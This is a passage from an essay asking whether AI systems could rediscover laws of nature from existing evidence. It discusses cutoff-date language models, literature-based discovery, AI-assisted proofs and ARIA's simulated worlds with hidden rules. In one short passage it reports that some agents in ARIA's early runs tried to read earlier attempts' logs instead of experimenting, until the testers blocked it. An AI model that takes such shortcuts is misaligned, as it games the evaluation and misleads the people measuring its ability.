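Kepler had to decide that mean distance and period were the quantities to compare, while also considering the planets' speeds, the regular solids and musical harmonies. Qin and Simon's participants did not have to choose the quantities, and they knew there was a law to find. Their success therefore supports the critics as much as Simon. If four people in fourteen can find the formula in a laboratory session, the search for a formula was probably the smaller part of Kepler's work.

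The critics' point is even clearer with STAHLp, a program by Donald Rose and Langley that "discovered" oxygen. It started from two statements. The first, from the older theory of combustion, was that mercury consists of calx of mercury (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, a substance that metals supposedly lose when heated. The second, from an experiment by Joseph Priestley, was that the calx consists of mercury and a colourless gas. Together they lead to the absurd conclusion that the calx contains itself and two other things. The program searched for the smallest change that would remove the contradiction and found that mercury must take up the gas when it becomes calx.

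Battleday and Gershman object that no chemist of the 1770s could have set the problem up this way. Chemists in continental Europe did not think air took part in chemical combination. The evidence that metals other than lead gain weight on heating was mixed, and the programmers left it out. The program also treated any substance that vanished from an equation as an error, whereas many chemists then believed substances could dissipate into nothing. Antoine Lavoisier had to change all this before anyone could write the two statements as a contradiction.

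This seems a fair reason not to say that BACON and STAHLp repeated the original discoveries. It shows that these programs did not choose their own data, but it doesn't show that no machine could.

### Orbits without Newton, and circles without ellipses

A machine can also predict well without finding a law. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' later positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, and searched for a formula that matched its outputs. The formulas they found were not Newton's law, and they varied with the sample of solar systems used. The network had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for positions but not for forces.

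MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes a study of five categories of predictive model in actual use. The more complex the system a model had to predict, the less closely the model matched the system's true rules.

Kepler found the same fault in his "vicarious hypothesis" by checking it against distances, which he had not used to fit it. The transformer could not make a comparable check. It also had not been trained on physics texts and could not write equations, so its failure is weak evidence about a language model that has been trained on physics textbooks and can run calculations.

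Pavel Panchekha, in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, gave ChatGPT Pro the problem that Kepler faced with Mars. He simulated 30 years of daily observations of a sun and a Mars-like planet, as seen from an Earth-like one, and gave ChatGPT the roughly 15,000 observations without labels. To stop it from recalling astronomy, he described them as readings from three probes in a "nanocircuit" experiment. He also told it that the underlying model was extremely simple and almost geometrical.

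The data were precise enough for the task. Panchekha gave angles to a thousandth of a degree, and Kepler had been able to tell that his circle was wrong from an error of 8 arcminutes, which is more than 130 times as large.

ChatGPT ran for 67 minutes and found a cycle of about 2.1 years in the planet's readings. Panchekha thinks this brought it very close to Kepler's method of comparing observations made one Martian year apart. It then added more and more cycles to the fit, as Ptolemy might have done. Later it tried adding two circular motions together, which amounts to Copernicus's arrangement, but it never got from circles to ellipses. When Panchekha told it that the answer involved two ellipses, it worked for another 41 minutes and concluded that the data supported this well.

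Panchekha calls the model's insight "Copernican, but not Keplerian". He admits that he may have made the task too hard by hiding that the readings were positions on a sphere. That is a serious handicap, because Kepler had read Copernicus and knew that he was looking at planets from a moving planet. The disguise also removed the physical reasoning Kepler had used to choose the ellipse over other ovals. The test was a single attempt with one model, and Panchekha does not give the model's version.

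### When the model already knows the answer

Panchekha had to disguise the problem because the training data of any current language model includes text about Kepler. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how much such knowledge helps. A model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had to identify which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of the evidence. The pairs included relativity versus Lorentz's ether theory, and quasicrystals versus the more conventional explanation that Linus Pauling preferred.

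The model was right in 87 per cent of 60 trials when the test used the real names, but in 48 per cent, no better than guessing, when the experimenters renamed every term. For quasicrystals the score fell from 100 per cent to 50. Relativity was the exception. Its score stayed at 100 per cent because the formula contains the factor (1 − *v*<sup>2</sup>)<sup>−1/2</sup>, which is recognizable whatever *v* is called.

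The experiment shows that a correct answer about relativity proves very little if the model has read about the theory, so a fair test needs a cutoff-trained model, one trained only on text written before a chosen date. A larger model might do better on the renamed cases, so the result doesn't mean that language models can only remember.

### A library that ends in 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) repeats his question.

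A model given the complete literature up to a 1911 cutoff would start with the equivalence principle, which Einstein published in 1907. It would still have to find curved space-time and the field equations, which would be a remarkable result. Testing whether a model could also find the equivalence principle would require a cutoff of 1906.

In 2026, David Benrimoh and colleagues proposed a fuller procedure called the Einstein Test. A committee of experts picks a past breakthrough and assembles everything known before it. The system trains on this material, and the testers check that it had no access to anything later. They pose the unsolved problem and wait until the system produces an answer or stops without one. To pass, it must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

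The Einstein Test also gives the system a team of human assistants. On request, the team supplies data from any experiment that people could have done at the time, and it has somebody carry out any feasible experiment the system proposes. These provisions make the test a good measure of whether an AI can do science, but a pass would support the sufficiency claim only if the system had requested no new data. A record of its requests would also be valuable because it would show which experiments the system needed.

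Benrimoh and colleagues warn that the testers' instructions could steer the system by pointing to facts whose importance became clear only later. Their own suggested test for special relativity does this by asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Hardly anyone before 1905 thought that moving clocks ran slow, so the question gives away much of the theory.

### Hla's model of 1900

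Michael Hla has tried something like this on a small scale. He trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of pre-1900 text. It can process at most 2,048 tokens at a time, far fewer than Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity contains.

Hla's model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* says that after the general text, he trained the model further on old physics texts, then on examples of physics questions and answers. He then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The prompts described observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, and the model had to work out why. The subjects included the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the radiation given off by hot bodies, and radioactive decay.

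One version of Hla's model scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, with a modern language model judging the answers. He names a later version as the best. He reported partial successes but had doubts about them.

There is good reason for doubt, because the prompts supplied the anomalies, and some of the evidence behind them came after 1900. Philipp Lenard found in 1902 that brighter light does not give the ejected electrons more energy, and Einstein's 1905 explanation of the photoelectric effect depended on that result. A prompt that includes Lenard's result gives the model evidence from after 1900 and identifies it as important.

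Scoring can also pass on modern knowledge, even if no modern text does, because whatever assigns the rewards must be able to recognize good physics. Each yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit of information, but training uses a great many of them. A judge with modern knowledge may also read the right answer into a vague one. For example, Victorian libraries contained Newton's theory that light is a stream of particles, so a sentence about light arriving in separate portions may have nothing to do with quantum theory.

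The training text also included some writing from after 1900. On another card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla states that his standard base model "includes some post-1900 data", and he trained a separate series of models without it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) adds that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from responses that a modern language model had written freely.

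Hla also made *GPT-1905*, a model of the same size trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers from before 1905. According to Hla, its training data includes Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. That makes it a better starting point for trying to reproduce Einstein's discovery, though the model card gives no results of such an attempt.

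### talkie and the model from 1913

Levine and colleagues released a larger model, the 13-billion-parameter talkie, in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including scientific journals, patents, newspapers and books. They chose that cutoff because American copyright on the text had expired.

They calculated how much probability talkie gave to the words in nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The probability fell for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They also showed it a few examples of computer programs and asked it to write more. It could produce only one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In its best result, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

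Levine and colleagues report contamination in talkie, although they describe models like it as free of contamination "by construction". An earlier version contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the released one contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They filtered the collection for anachronisms, but the filter missed some. Later text can get in when a library has catalogued a modern edition under the work's original date, or when an editor has added an introduction or footnotes to an old book.

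Levine and colleagues first trained the chat version on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then used two modern models: Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. In *Introducing talkie*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that this could also introduce anachronisms. The version without the chat training would be safer for a test of discovery, though harder to question.

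Levine and colleagues list later inventions that such a model might rediscover, including Alan Turing's 1936 account of computing machines, but they report no attempt at a scientific discovery. A cutoff of 1930 is too late for relativity but suits Dirac's prediction of the anti-electron almost perfectly. By the end of that year, Dirac's equation, his suggestion that the holes were protons and Oppenheimer's objection had all been published in English, but his prediction of the anti-electron had not. Someone could ask the model what the holes must be, provided that its training data includes those papers and nothing later about positrons.

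*A Language Model from 1913*, published in June 2026, describes TypewriterLM, a model whose cutoff is close to the one Hassabis suggested. It learned to answer questions only from wording found in historical sources, which avoids one weakness of GPT-1900 and talkie. Its makers also tested it for knowledge of events after its cutoff. On a standard set of school science questions, it does about as well as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Even the largest historical models its makers tested correctly recalled only a modest fraction of events from before their cutoffs.

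### Leakage, hints and size

A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date might seem to discover relativity because later text about it leaked into the training data. If just one in 10,000 of Hla's 22 billion tokens came from after 1900, that would be 2.2 million tokens, or roughly twenty books. One popular book on relativity would be enough to invalidate the test. Leakage matters less when a model fails, because a model that fails with leaked text would probably have failed without it.

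Hints in the prompt are harder to detect than leaked text, because every word of the prompt can come from the right period. Suppose a physicist of 1900 knew a thousand puzzling facts, and three of them were the ones needed to find a new theory. There are about 166 million ways to choose three facts from a thousand, so a prompt that mentions only the right three supplies about 27 bits of information. Yudkowsky calculated that singling out one hypothesis in a hundred million takes the same amount. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter made the same objection to BACON, and it applies to any test in which someone who knows the answer writes the question.

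These models are so small that their failures are hard to interpret. The table compares their training compute with that of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, using the common estimate that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Tokens | Training operations | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | about 1/700 |
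| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 billion | 40 billion | 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | about 1/400 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | about 1/16 |
| GPT-3 | about 2019 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1 |

GPT-3 got fewer than a third of two-digit multiplications right, and nobody could have inferred from this that language models would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad five years later. A failure by talkie or GPT-1900 is equally weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

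Making the historical models much larger will be difficult because there isn't enough old text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 models in 2024. The supply from before 1911 is even smaller, and much of it is badly transcribed. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, training on text from ordinary scanning software was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on text transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent.

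Language is another limit. Levine and colleagues used mainly English text because they could check it themselves. But Einstein, Planck and Lorentz published much of their most important work in German, so an English library of 1911 would lack many of the papers available to a physicist in Berlin. If a model failed to find relativity in that library, the missing papers might be the reason.

For now, a success would be suspect because of possible leakage and hints, and a failure would be weak evidence because the models are small and their training data is limited. The most persuasive result would be a derivation that others could follow step by step, from a model whose full training data they could search. Even if a sentence about relativity had leaked into that data, it would probably not contain the derivation.

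### Zahavy's argument that models cannot jump

Zahavy argues that a language model would fail to discover general relativity for a deeper reason than its size or training data. He takes the word "jump" from a letter in which Einstein described the step from experience to the axioms of a theory.

1. Einstein could not have reached the equivalence principle by induction, because Newton's theory fitted the data so well that it left almost no errors to learn from.
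2. He could not have deduced it, because it was one of his starting assumptions.
3. So he reached it by abduction, which in his case meant imagining what a person in a falling or accelerating box would feel.
4. A language model handles words without any experience of what they refer to, so it cannot do this.

Zahavy grants that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915. He thinks it might also notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with a constant speed of light, and find the mistake about weak fields that delayed Einstein for two years. In Hassabis's test, a model with a complete library up to 1911 would have the equivalence principle from the start. If it found the field equations, Zahavy could therefore say that it had done the part he always thought possible.

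According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy also accepts that language models can perform ordinary abduction, such as a doctor's choice between known diseases. The discovery of Neptune seems to fit this category, because astronomers already knew that one planet can disturb another's orbit, so an unseen planet was a familiar kind of explanation. Even if Zahavy is right, his argument only rules out language models making discoveries that need a new kind of idea.

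The first step depends on what counts as an error. The conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity was also an error, and physicists could find it without data, as Zahavy grants. He is also too quick to infer what a model can do from how it learns. A language model learns by predicting words, but someone can then ask it to look for contradictions between two theories. Nothing about its training restricts it to fitting planetary orbits.

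The second and third steps give too much weight to bodily feeling. A person could work out on paper, from Newton's mechanics, that dropped objects of every kind reach the floor of a steadily accelerating box together, just as they do under gravity. Einstein extended this match between acceleration and gravity to every experiment, including those with light. Nobody has felt a beam of light bend, so it is hard to see how bodily experience could have supplied that part.

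Even if the story about Einstein is true, it is not enough to support the argument, because there may be other ways to reach the same theory. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports a reply by a critic named Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached the same field equations from special relativity and quantum field theory. Feynman treated gravity as the effect of a massless particle, the graviton, and deduced much of the rest. His derivation shows that the equations can be reached without Einstein's elevator thought experiment, although Feynman already knew the result he was aiming for, and Einstein could not have taken this route because quantum field theory did not exist in 1915.

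Balani and Panda add the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of

*E* = *h*ν

where ν is the frequency of the radiation and *h* is a constant. He needed no bodily sensation for this, and they are right that it counts against Zahavy. Their history is less reliable. They say that Planck was responding to a classical prediction of infinite energy and that there was no dataset to learn from. In fact, Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum had just measured radiation at long wavelengths and found that the accepted formula failed. Planck first found a formula that fitted their results and then looked for a way to derive it. Dirac's anti-electron is a better example, since no anomalous measurement prompted it.

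In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) makes a narrower reply about discoveries in which someone recognizes that two separately developed structures are the same. He argues that a good diagram or notation can reveal the match to a reasoner without a body. His one example is a model that looked at a figure from a theory of gravitational waves. It proposed that the mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from the distorted images of galaxies, and then checked the match. Farmer does not claim that this shows general scientific creativity, but if the episode withstands scrutiny, this one case is enough to refute the claim that such a step requires a body.

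He also points out that people with bodies wrote the text that language models learn from. Perhaps only a creature that falls could have invented the concept of weight, but a later reasoner can use the concept without ever falling. Zahavy would reply that the equivalence principle required a concept that was not yet in any text. Yet the ideas it was built from, including acceleration, weight and the equal fall of all bodies, had been in print for more than two centuries.

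Zahavy's proposed remedy is a world model, a system that learns to simulate physical surroundings and lets an AI act in them. He imagines the AI cutting the cable of a simulated elevator. Such a system might well help an AI explore ideas. But if the simulator is trained on video of ordinary life, that video probably includes very little footage from inside a freely falling box. If programmers build Newton's laws into it, the simulation will show what a language model could have calculated from the same laws.

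Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tried to make part of the question measurable. They gave models small tables with a hidden part to fill in, first on their own and then with conditions that ruled out the natural answer. In the simplest case, one input leads to one output through a hidden set, and the natural guess is that the set has one member. The added conditions are that some operation rearranges the set, that applying it twice restores the original order, that it leaves the member linked to the input in place, and that the set has at most three members. The only solution is a set of three members in which the operation fixes one and swaps the other two.

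Three of the strongest models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the conditions, and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all fourteen models, the natural answer appeared only once in 13,300 trials that excluded it, so these models do abandon a default answer once they are told what is wrong with it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied both the conditions and the form of the answer. Einstein had to decide for himself to treat the equal fall of all bodies as a condition.

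## Whether the argument carries over to models trained on text

Leaked text and hints in the prompt can spoil any test in which a machine repeats an old discovery. New findings avoid both problems, so they are a better test of the transfer premise, that an AI system could do what Kepler and the others did. The idea that the published literature contains findings nobody has noticed is older than language models, and its best-known example concerns fish oil.

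### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small arteries of the fingers close, so the fingers turn white and numb. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help. He had seen no patients and done no experiments. He had read two sets of medical articles, which together gave him this argument:

1. Eicosapentaenoic acid, a fatty acid in fish oil, can make blood less viscous.
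2. Doctors had found abnormally viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's syndrome.
3. So fish oil might benefit those patients.

Swanson found similar links through platelet clumping and the tightening of blood vessels. Neither set of articles cited the other, and no other article cited the two together. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) claim only that nobody had published such an idea, and admit that somebody may have had it privately.

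Doctors at Albany Medical College reported a clinical trial in 1988 and published it in full in 1989 as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*. They gave 32 patients twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, then timed how long cold took to stop the blood flow in one finger. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time rose from 31 minutes to 46.5. The benefit appeared only in patients with no underlying disease. Among those whose attacks the doctors could trigger at the start, five of the 11 on fish oil later stopped having them, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. The paper reports a probability of 0.05 for this difference, but a simple exact calculation suggests that a split at least this favourable would occur about one time in eight if fish oil did nothing.

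Swanson (1989) presented the trial as support for his method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, but "verification" overstates what one small trial can show. *Cold responses and hormonal echoes*, a recent review of Raynaud's, cites the same trial and still concludes only that fish oil may make symptoms less severe. The doctors may also have had the idea independently, as Lecoq found gallium without Mendeleev's help. Swanson proposed a new hypothesis from existing evidence, and it later gained some support, but nobody has established it.

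By 1996 Swanson and his colleague Neil Smalheiser had published seven examples. In the second, Swanson found eleven indirect links between magnesium deficiency and migraine. More than a dozen research groups later reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement in patients who took supplements. Swanson and Smalheiser also found a link suggesting that the drug indomethacin might worsen thinking in Alzheimer's patients, although earlier evidence had suggested it might protect against the disease.

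Seven examples chosen by the people who devised the method cannot show how often it works, because the method produces far more candidates than anyone could test. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes an automatic ranking of candidates by how many links they shared with Raynaud's. Fish oil ranked 1,025th, and 1,512th on a second measure intended to reflect relevance better. Swanson had not searched an open list this way, so the ranking doesn't exactly reproduce his search. But a hospital testing the candidates in order would have run a thousand trials before it reached fish oil.

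Swanson and Smalheiser's software listed the words that two sets of article titles had in common, and an expert judged which of them pointed to a real connection. A language model trained on both sets of articles would not need a person to bring them together, but it would still have to pick out a real connection, such as the one Swanson proposed for fish oil, from many possibilities.

### The co-scientist and the borrowed tails

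In February 2025, Google announced an "AI co-scientist", a group of AI agents that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses, built on its Gemini 2.0 model. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave it a problem his team had solved but not yet published.

The problem concerned phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches only to certain bacteria. Penadés studies stretches of bacterial DNA that use phages to spread. Some make their own heads but no tails. Identical copies had turned up in different species of bacteria, which was puzzling because most phages infect only a narrow range of hosts. The team had found that the heads join with tails from several kinds of phage, and each kind of tail lets the DNA enter different bacteria.

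After two days the co-scientist returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first matched the team's answer. Penadés was surprised and asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google told him it did not.

However, much of the answer had already been published. In 2023, Penadés and his colleagues published a paper showing that these pieces of DNA take only the tails of phages to spread. New Scientist reported that the co-scientist had that paper to work from. It still had to propose that the tails could come from phages that infect other species, but that is a much smaller step than working out the whole mechanism. Penadés told the magazine that everything had been published in separate pieces and that the system had put them together.

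That makes the case much like Swanson's, except that Penadés knew the answer when he chose the question and the background material. The system still ranked the right hypothesis above four others, which is good evidence that a model can make a short inference from recent papers when an expert has pointed it to the right ones.

News reports contrasted the co-scientist's two days with the roughly ten years Penadés's team had spent. The comparison is unfair to the team, who spent much of that time doing experiments, including the ones behind the 2023 paper. A system given the same question ten years earlier could not have read that paper. The team's earlier laboratory tests of the mechanism were also the only reason people could tell that the co-scientist's first choice was right.

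### New results by reasoning alone

OpenAI's work in 2026 includes results that needed no laboratory. One concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Physicists use a quantity called an amplitude to calculate how likely a collision is. They had generally assumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when one gluon spins the opposite way to all the others. Andrew Strominger of Harvard and several colleagues found that it can be nonzero when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way.

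The physicists worked out the amplitude by hand for up to six gluons, but the expressions kept getting longer. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, simplified them, found a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model then reasoned for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and proved it. The physicists checked the proof and confirmed that the formula satisfied the standard equations for amplitudes.

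In mathematics, *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) points to an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid of 10 by 10 points, 180 pairs are next to each other, but 288 pairs are a chess knight's move apart. Shrinking the grid until a knight's move is one unit long therefore gives more pairs one unit apart. Erdős showed that larger grids do better still, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than these grids. The OpenAI model disproved this by combining techniques from two fields of mathematics. The paper also mentions Anthropic's model Fable, which found a counterexample to another well-known conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture. The counterexample was hard to understand until people worked out its geometric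 meaning.

These results are strong evidence that models can produce long, original arguments, but much weaker evidence that they can discover how nature works, because a proof shows only what follows from its assumptions. Helmholtz's theorem about vortices is still true, but checking it could not have shown that Thomson was wrong that atoms were vortices.

The gluon formula has the same limitation, although it belongs to physics. It applies only if the momenta are complex numbers or if space-time has two dimensions of time, so no collider could test it directly. The proof established a result about the accepted theory of gluons. Finding out whether real gluons obey that theory took experiments, which had been done decades earlier.

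A model can also be useful in mathematics even if most of its proofs fail, because mathematicians can discard the failures with little effort, and a program such as Lean can check any proof written in its formal language. Ruling out a wrong theory of nature may require an eclipse expedition or an experiment with a tank holding thousands of tonnes of water.

### Invented laws and real experiments

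ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, set up almost the opposite test, in which models had to experiment because they could not deduce the answers from anything they had read. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each had about five hidden rules, deliberately unlike those on Earth, and three to six simulated instruments. Rowstron and Chadha have kept the rules secret so that future models cannot learn them in training.

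Every model used the same framework, called Albert. One agent explores the world with the instruments. A second proposes several hypotheses, with an experiment to test each. A third chooses which to pursue, and a fourth carries out the experiment. When the records grow too long, a fifth summarizes them. Albert repeats this cycle until it concludes that it has found all the rules or 24 hours have passed. The table gives the results for the newest OpenAI and Google models tested.

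| World | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | all rules but one | all rules |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | at most 3 of 5 in each | at most 3 of 5 in each |

GPT-5.5 therefore found at most about 18 of roughly 25 rules. In ecology, genetics and physics, there were some rules that no model found. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and both companies have since released stronger models, so these figures are probably out of date.

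The scoring was generous in some ways. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run. A model with a 30 per cent chance of a perfect run on each attempt has about a 66 per cent chance of at least one perfect run in three. The scoring also did not penalize false rules, so a model that found three real rules and invented two others could score as well as one that reported only the three. But a partly correct rule earned nothing. Other models did the grading, and people checked many of the results.

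Sceptics had told ARIA that language models could discover only simple variations on rules they had already seen. Finding all five rules of an unfamiliar chemistry counts against that, unless the rules were more familiar than they looked. Rowstron and Chadha worry that worlds that models help to design might be biased in the models' favour.

In early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing their own experiments. Rowstron and Chadha blocked this because it made the runs depend on one another. But a researcher could test the sufficiency claim directly by giving a model the complete log of another model's experiments, but no instruments, and counting how many rules it found. If it did as well as a model that could experiment, reasoning over existing evidence would have been enough in that world.

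A second ARIA trial measured how efficiently models experiment. They had to mix 40 ingredients to make the best material they could, using noisy measurements, and they lost points for each experiment after the first 15. Rowstron and Chadha expected that letting the models write programs or keep notes on strategy would help, but found little benefit overall. When allowed to write programs, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, while GPT-5.4 used about 35. That difference matters little in a simulation. But if each experiment took a day, as many do in biology, a run would take Gemini 3.1 about five months and GPT-5.4 about five weeks, so Kelly's complaint that experiments take time applies much more to some models than to others.

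### Prediction without principles

Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into three categories: new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. They think AI systems still lack the ability to make the third kind, which they consider the most important. In the first category, AI systems have predicted the weather and the shapes of proteins. In the second, they have found new formulas, including one for the concentration of dark matter. For the third, Shalyt and colleagues list only a question mark.

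They also argue that AI has been moving away from principles. People first predicted eclipses from cycles, then found laws such as Kepler's, and later explained those laws with principles. Early AI programs such as BACON searched for explicit equations, but many of the most successful recent systems predict accurately without a human-readable equation.

In their view, the hard part is judging which new idea is worth the effort, rather than being creative. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture was creative, and "novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space," they write. The thousand candidates ranked above fish oil illustrate the problem. Experienced physicists sense which questions are worth asking, but they rarely write down how they decide, so models have little text to learn this from. Training also pushes models towards a field's consensus, whereas Einstein worked on relativity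 for a decade and Bednorz and Müller searched for superconductors where few others expected to find them.

The argument from persistence needs some care, because Einstein was at least as persistent about unified field theory, which led nowhere. A model trained to hold on to unpopular ideas would need some way to tell which ones were worth pursuing, and Einstein apparently had none.

The historical trend is also weaker evidence than it appears. Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge that it reflects what people have chosen to build. A network designed to forecast the weather would not produce a new principle of physics. The lack of new frameworks from AI also proves little so far, because human physicists rarely produce them either. Shalyt and colleagues consider the possibility that no simple, testable revolutions are left to find. They suggest giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws,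 much as ARIA has done, to find out whether the difficulty lies in the AI or in physics.

Their classification also supports the transfer premise more than they intend. They class Kepler's laws as new equations, a category in which AI already has some results, and the prediction of Neptune would fit their description of new solutions. The limits they ascribe to AI, if real, would rule out its repeating Einstein's discovery of general relativity but not Le Verrier's discovery of Neptune.

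### Missing data, missing skill and missing questions

Critics of the transfer premise disagree about what an AI system would lack, and each answer calls for a different remedy.

- The data may be missing, as Kelly says of ageing and Periodic Labs' investors say of materials. Only new observations would help.
- The reasoning skill may be missing, as Zahavy says of the jump to a new principle. A better model could then succeed with the same library.
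- The choice of question may be missing, as Shalyt and colleagues say. The model could find the answer if somebody asked, but it would not think to ask.

Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* uses cholera as an example of missing data. William Farr, who compiled England's mortality statistics, found that in the 1849 epidemic fewer Londoners died the higher they lived above the Thames. He blamed foul air collecting in low places, but those places were also closer to the polluted river. Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted where cholera would strike next, but could not have worked out that a microbe in water caused it, because nobody had recorded such a microbe.

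That seems right about the microbe but not about the water. In 1849 the London doctor John Snow proposed that people caught cholera by swallowing something from other patients, often in drinking water. He reasoned largely from existing evidence, including that the disease begins in the gut. In 1854 he obtained the addresses of people who had died and went house to house to find out which company supplied their water. Houses supplied from a sewage-filled stretch of the Thames had 315 deaths per 10,000 houses, while those whose company drew its water further upstream had 37. The death records didn't list each house's supplier, but Snow knew to look for it only because he had already asked whether water spread the disease.

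The table shows who chose the question in each of the newer cases.

| Case | Who chose the question | Evidence or starting point | How people checked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil, 1986 | Swanson | Published articles | A small clinical trial |
| AI co-scientist, 2025 | Penadés | Published articles, some of them his | His team's earlier experiments |
| Gluon formula, 2026 | Strominger and colleagues | An accepted theory and six-gluon calculations | A proof |
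| Unit distances, 2026 | Erdős | Known mathematics | A proof |
| ARIA's worlds, 2026 | Rowstron and Chadha | The models' own experiments | Comparison with the hidden rules |

In all four cases involving AI, a person chose the question, so the new results are mainly evidence about reasoning skill and provide little evidence about the ability that Shalyt and colleagues think is missing. The results don't show that models cannot choose good questions, because nobody in these cases asked them to.

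The historical cases are most relevant to the problem of missing data. The work of Kepler, Le Verrier and Einstein shows that existing evidence is sometimes enough to propose the right answer, whoever or whatever does the reasoning. It does not show that today's evidence on ageing or materials is enough, since fields differ so much in how well their evidence isolates a cause. It also cannot show that a machine has the necessary skill, because humans did the reasoning in those cases.

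The historical cases differ in who chose the question. Arago urged Le Verrier to work on Uranus, which astronomers already knew was straying from its predicted path, so a machine given the same task would only have needed to calculate. Brahe assigned Mars to Kepler, but it was Kepler who decided to look for a physical cause of its motion, and that decision led him to the ellipse. Nobody asked Einstein to explain why all bodies fall at the same rate, because other physicists did not think it needed explaining.
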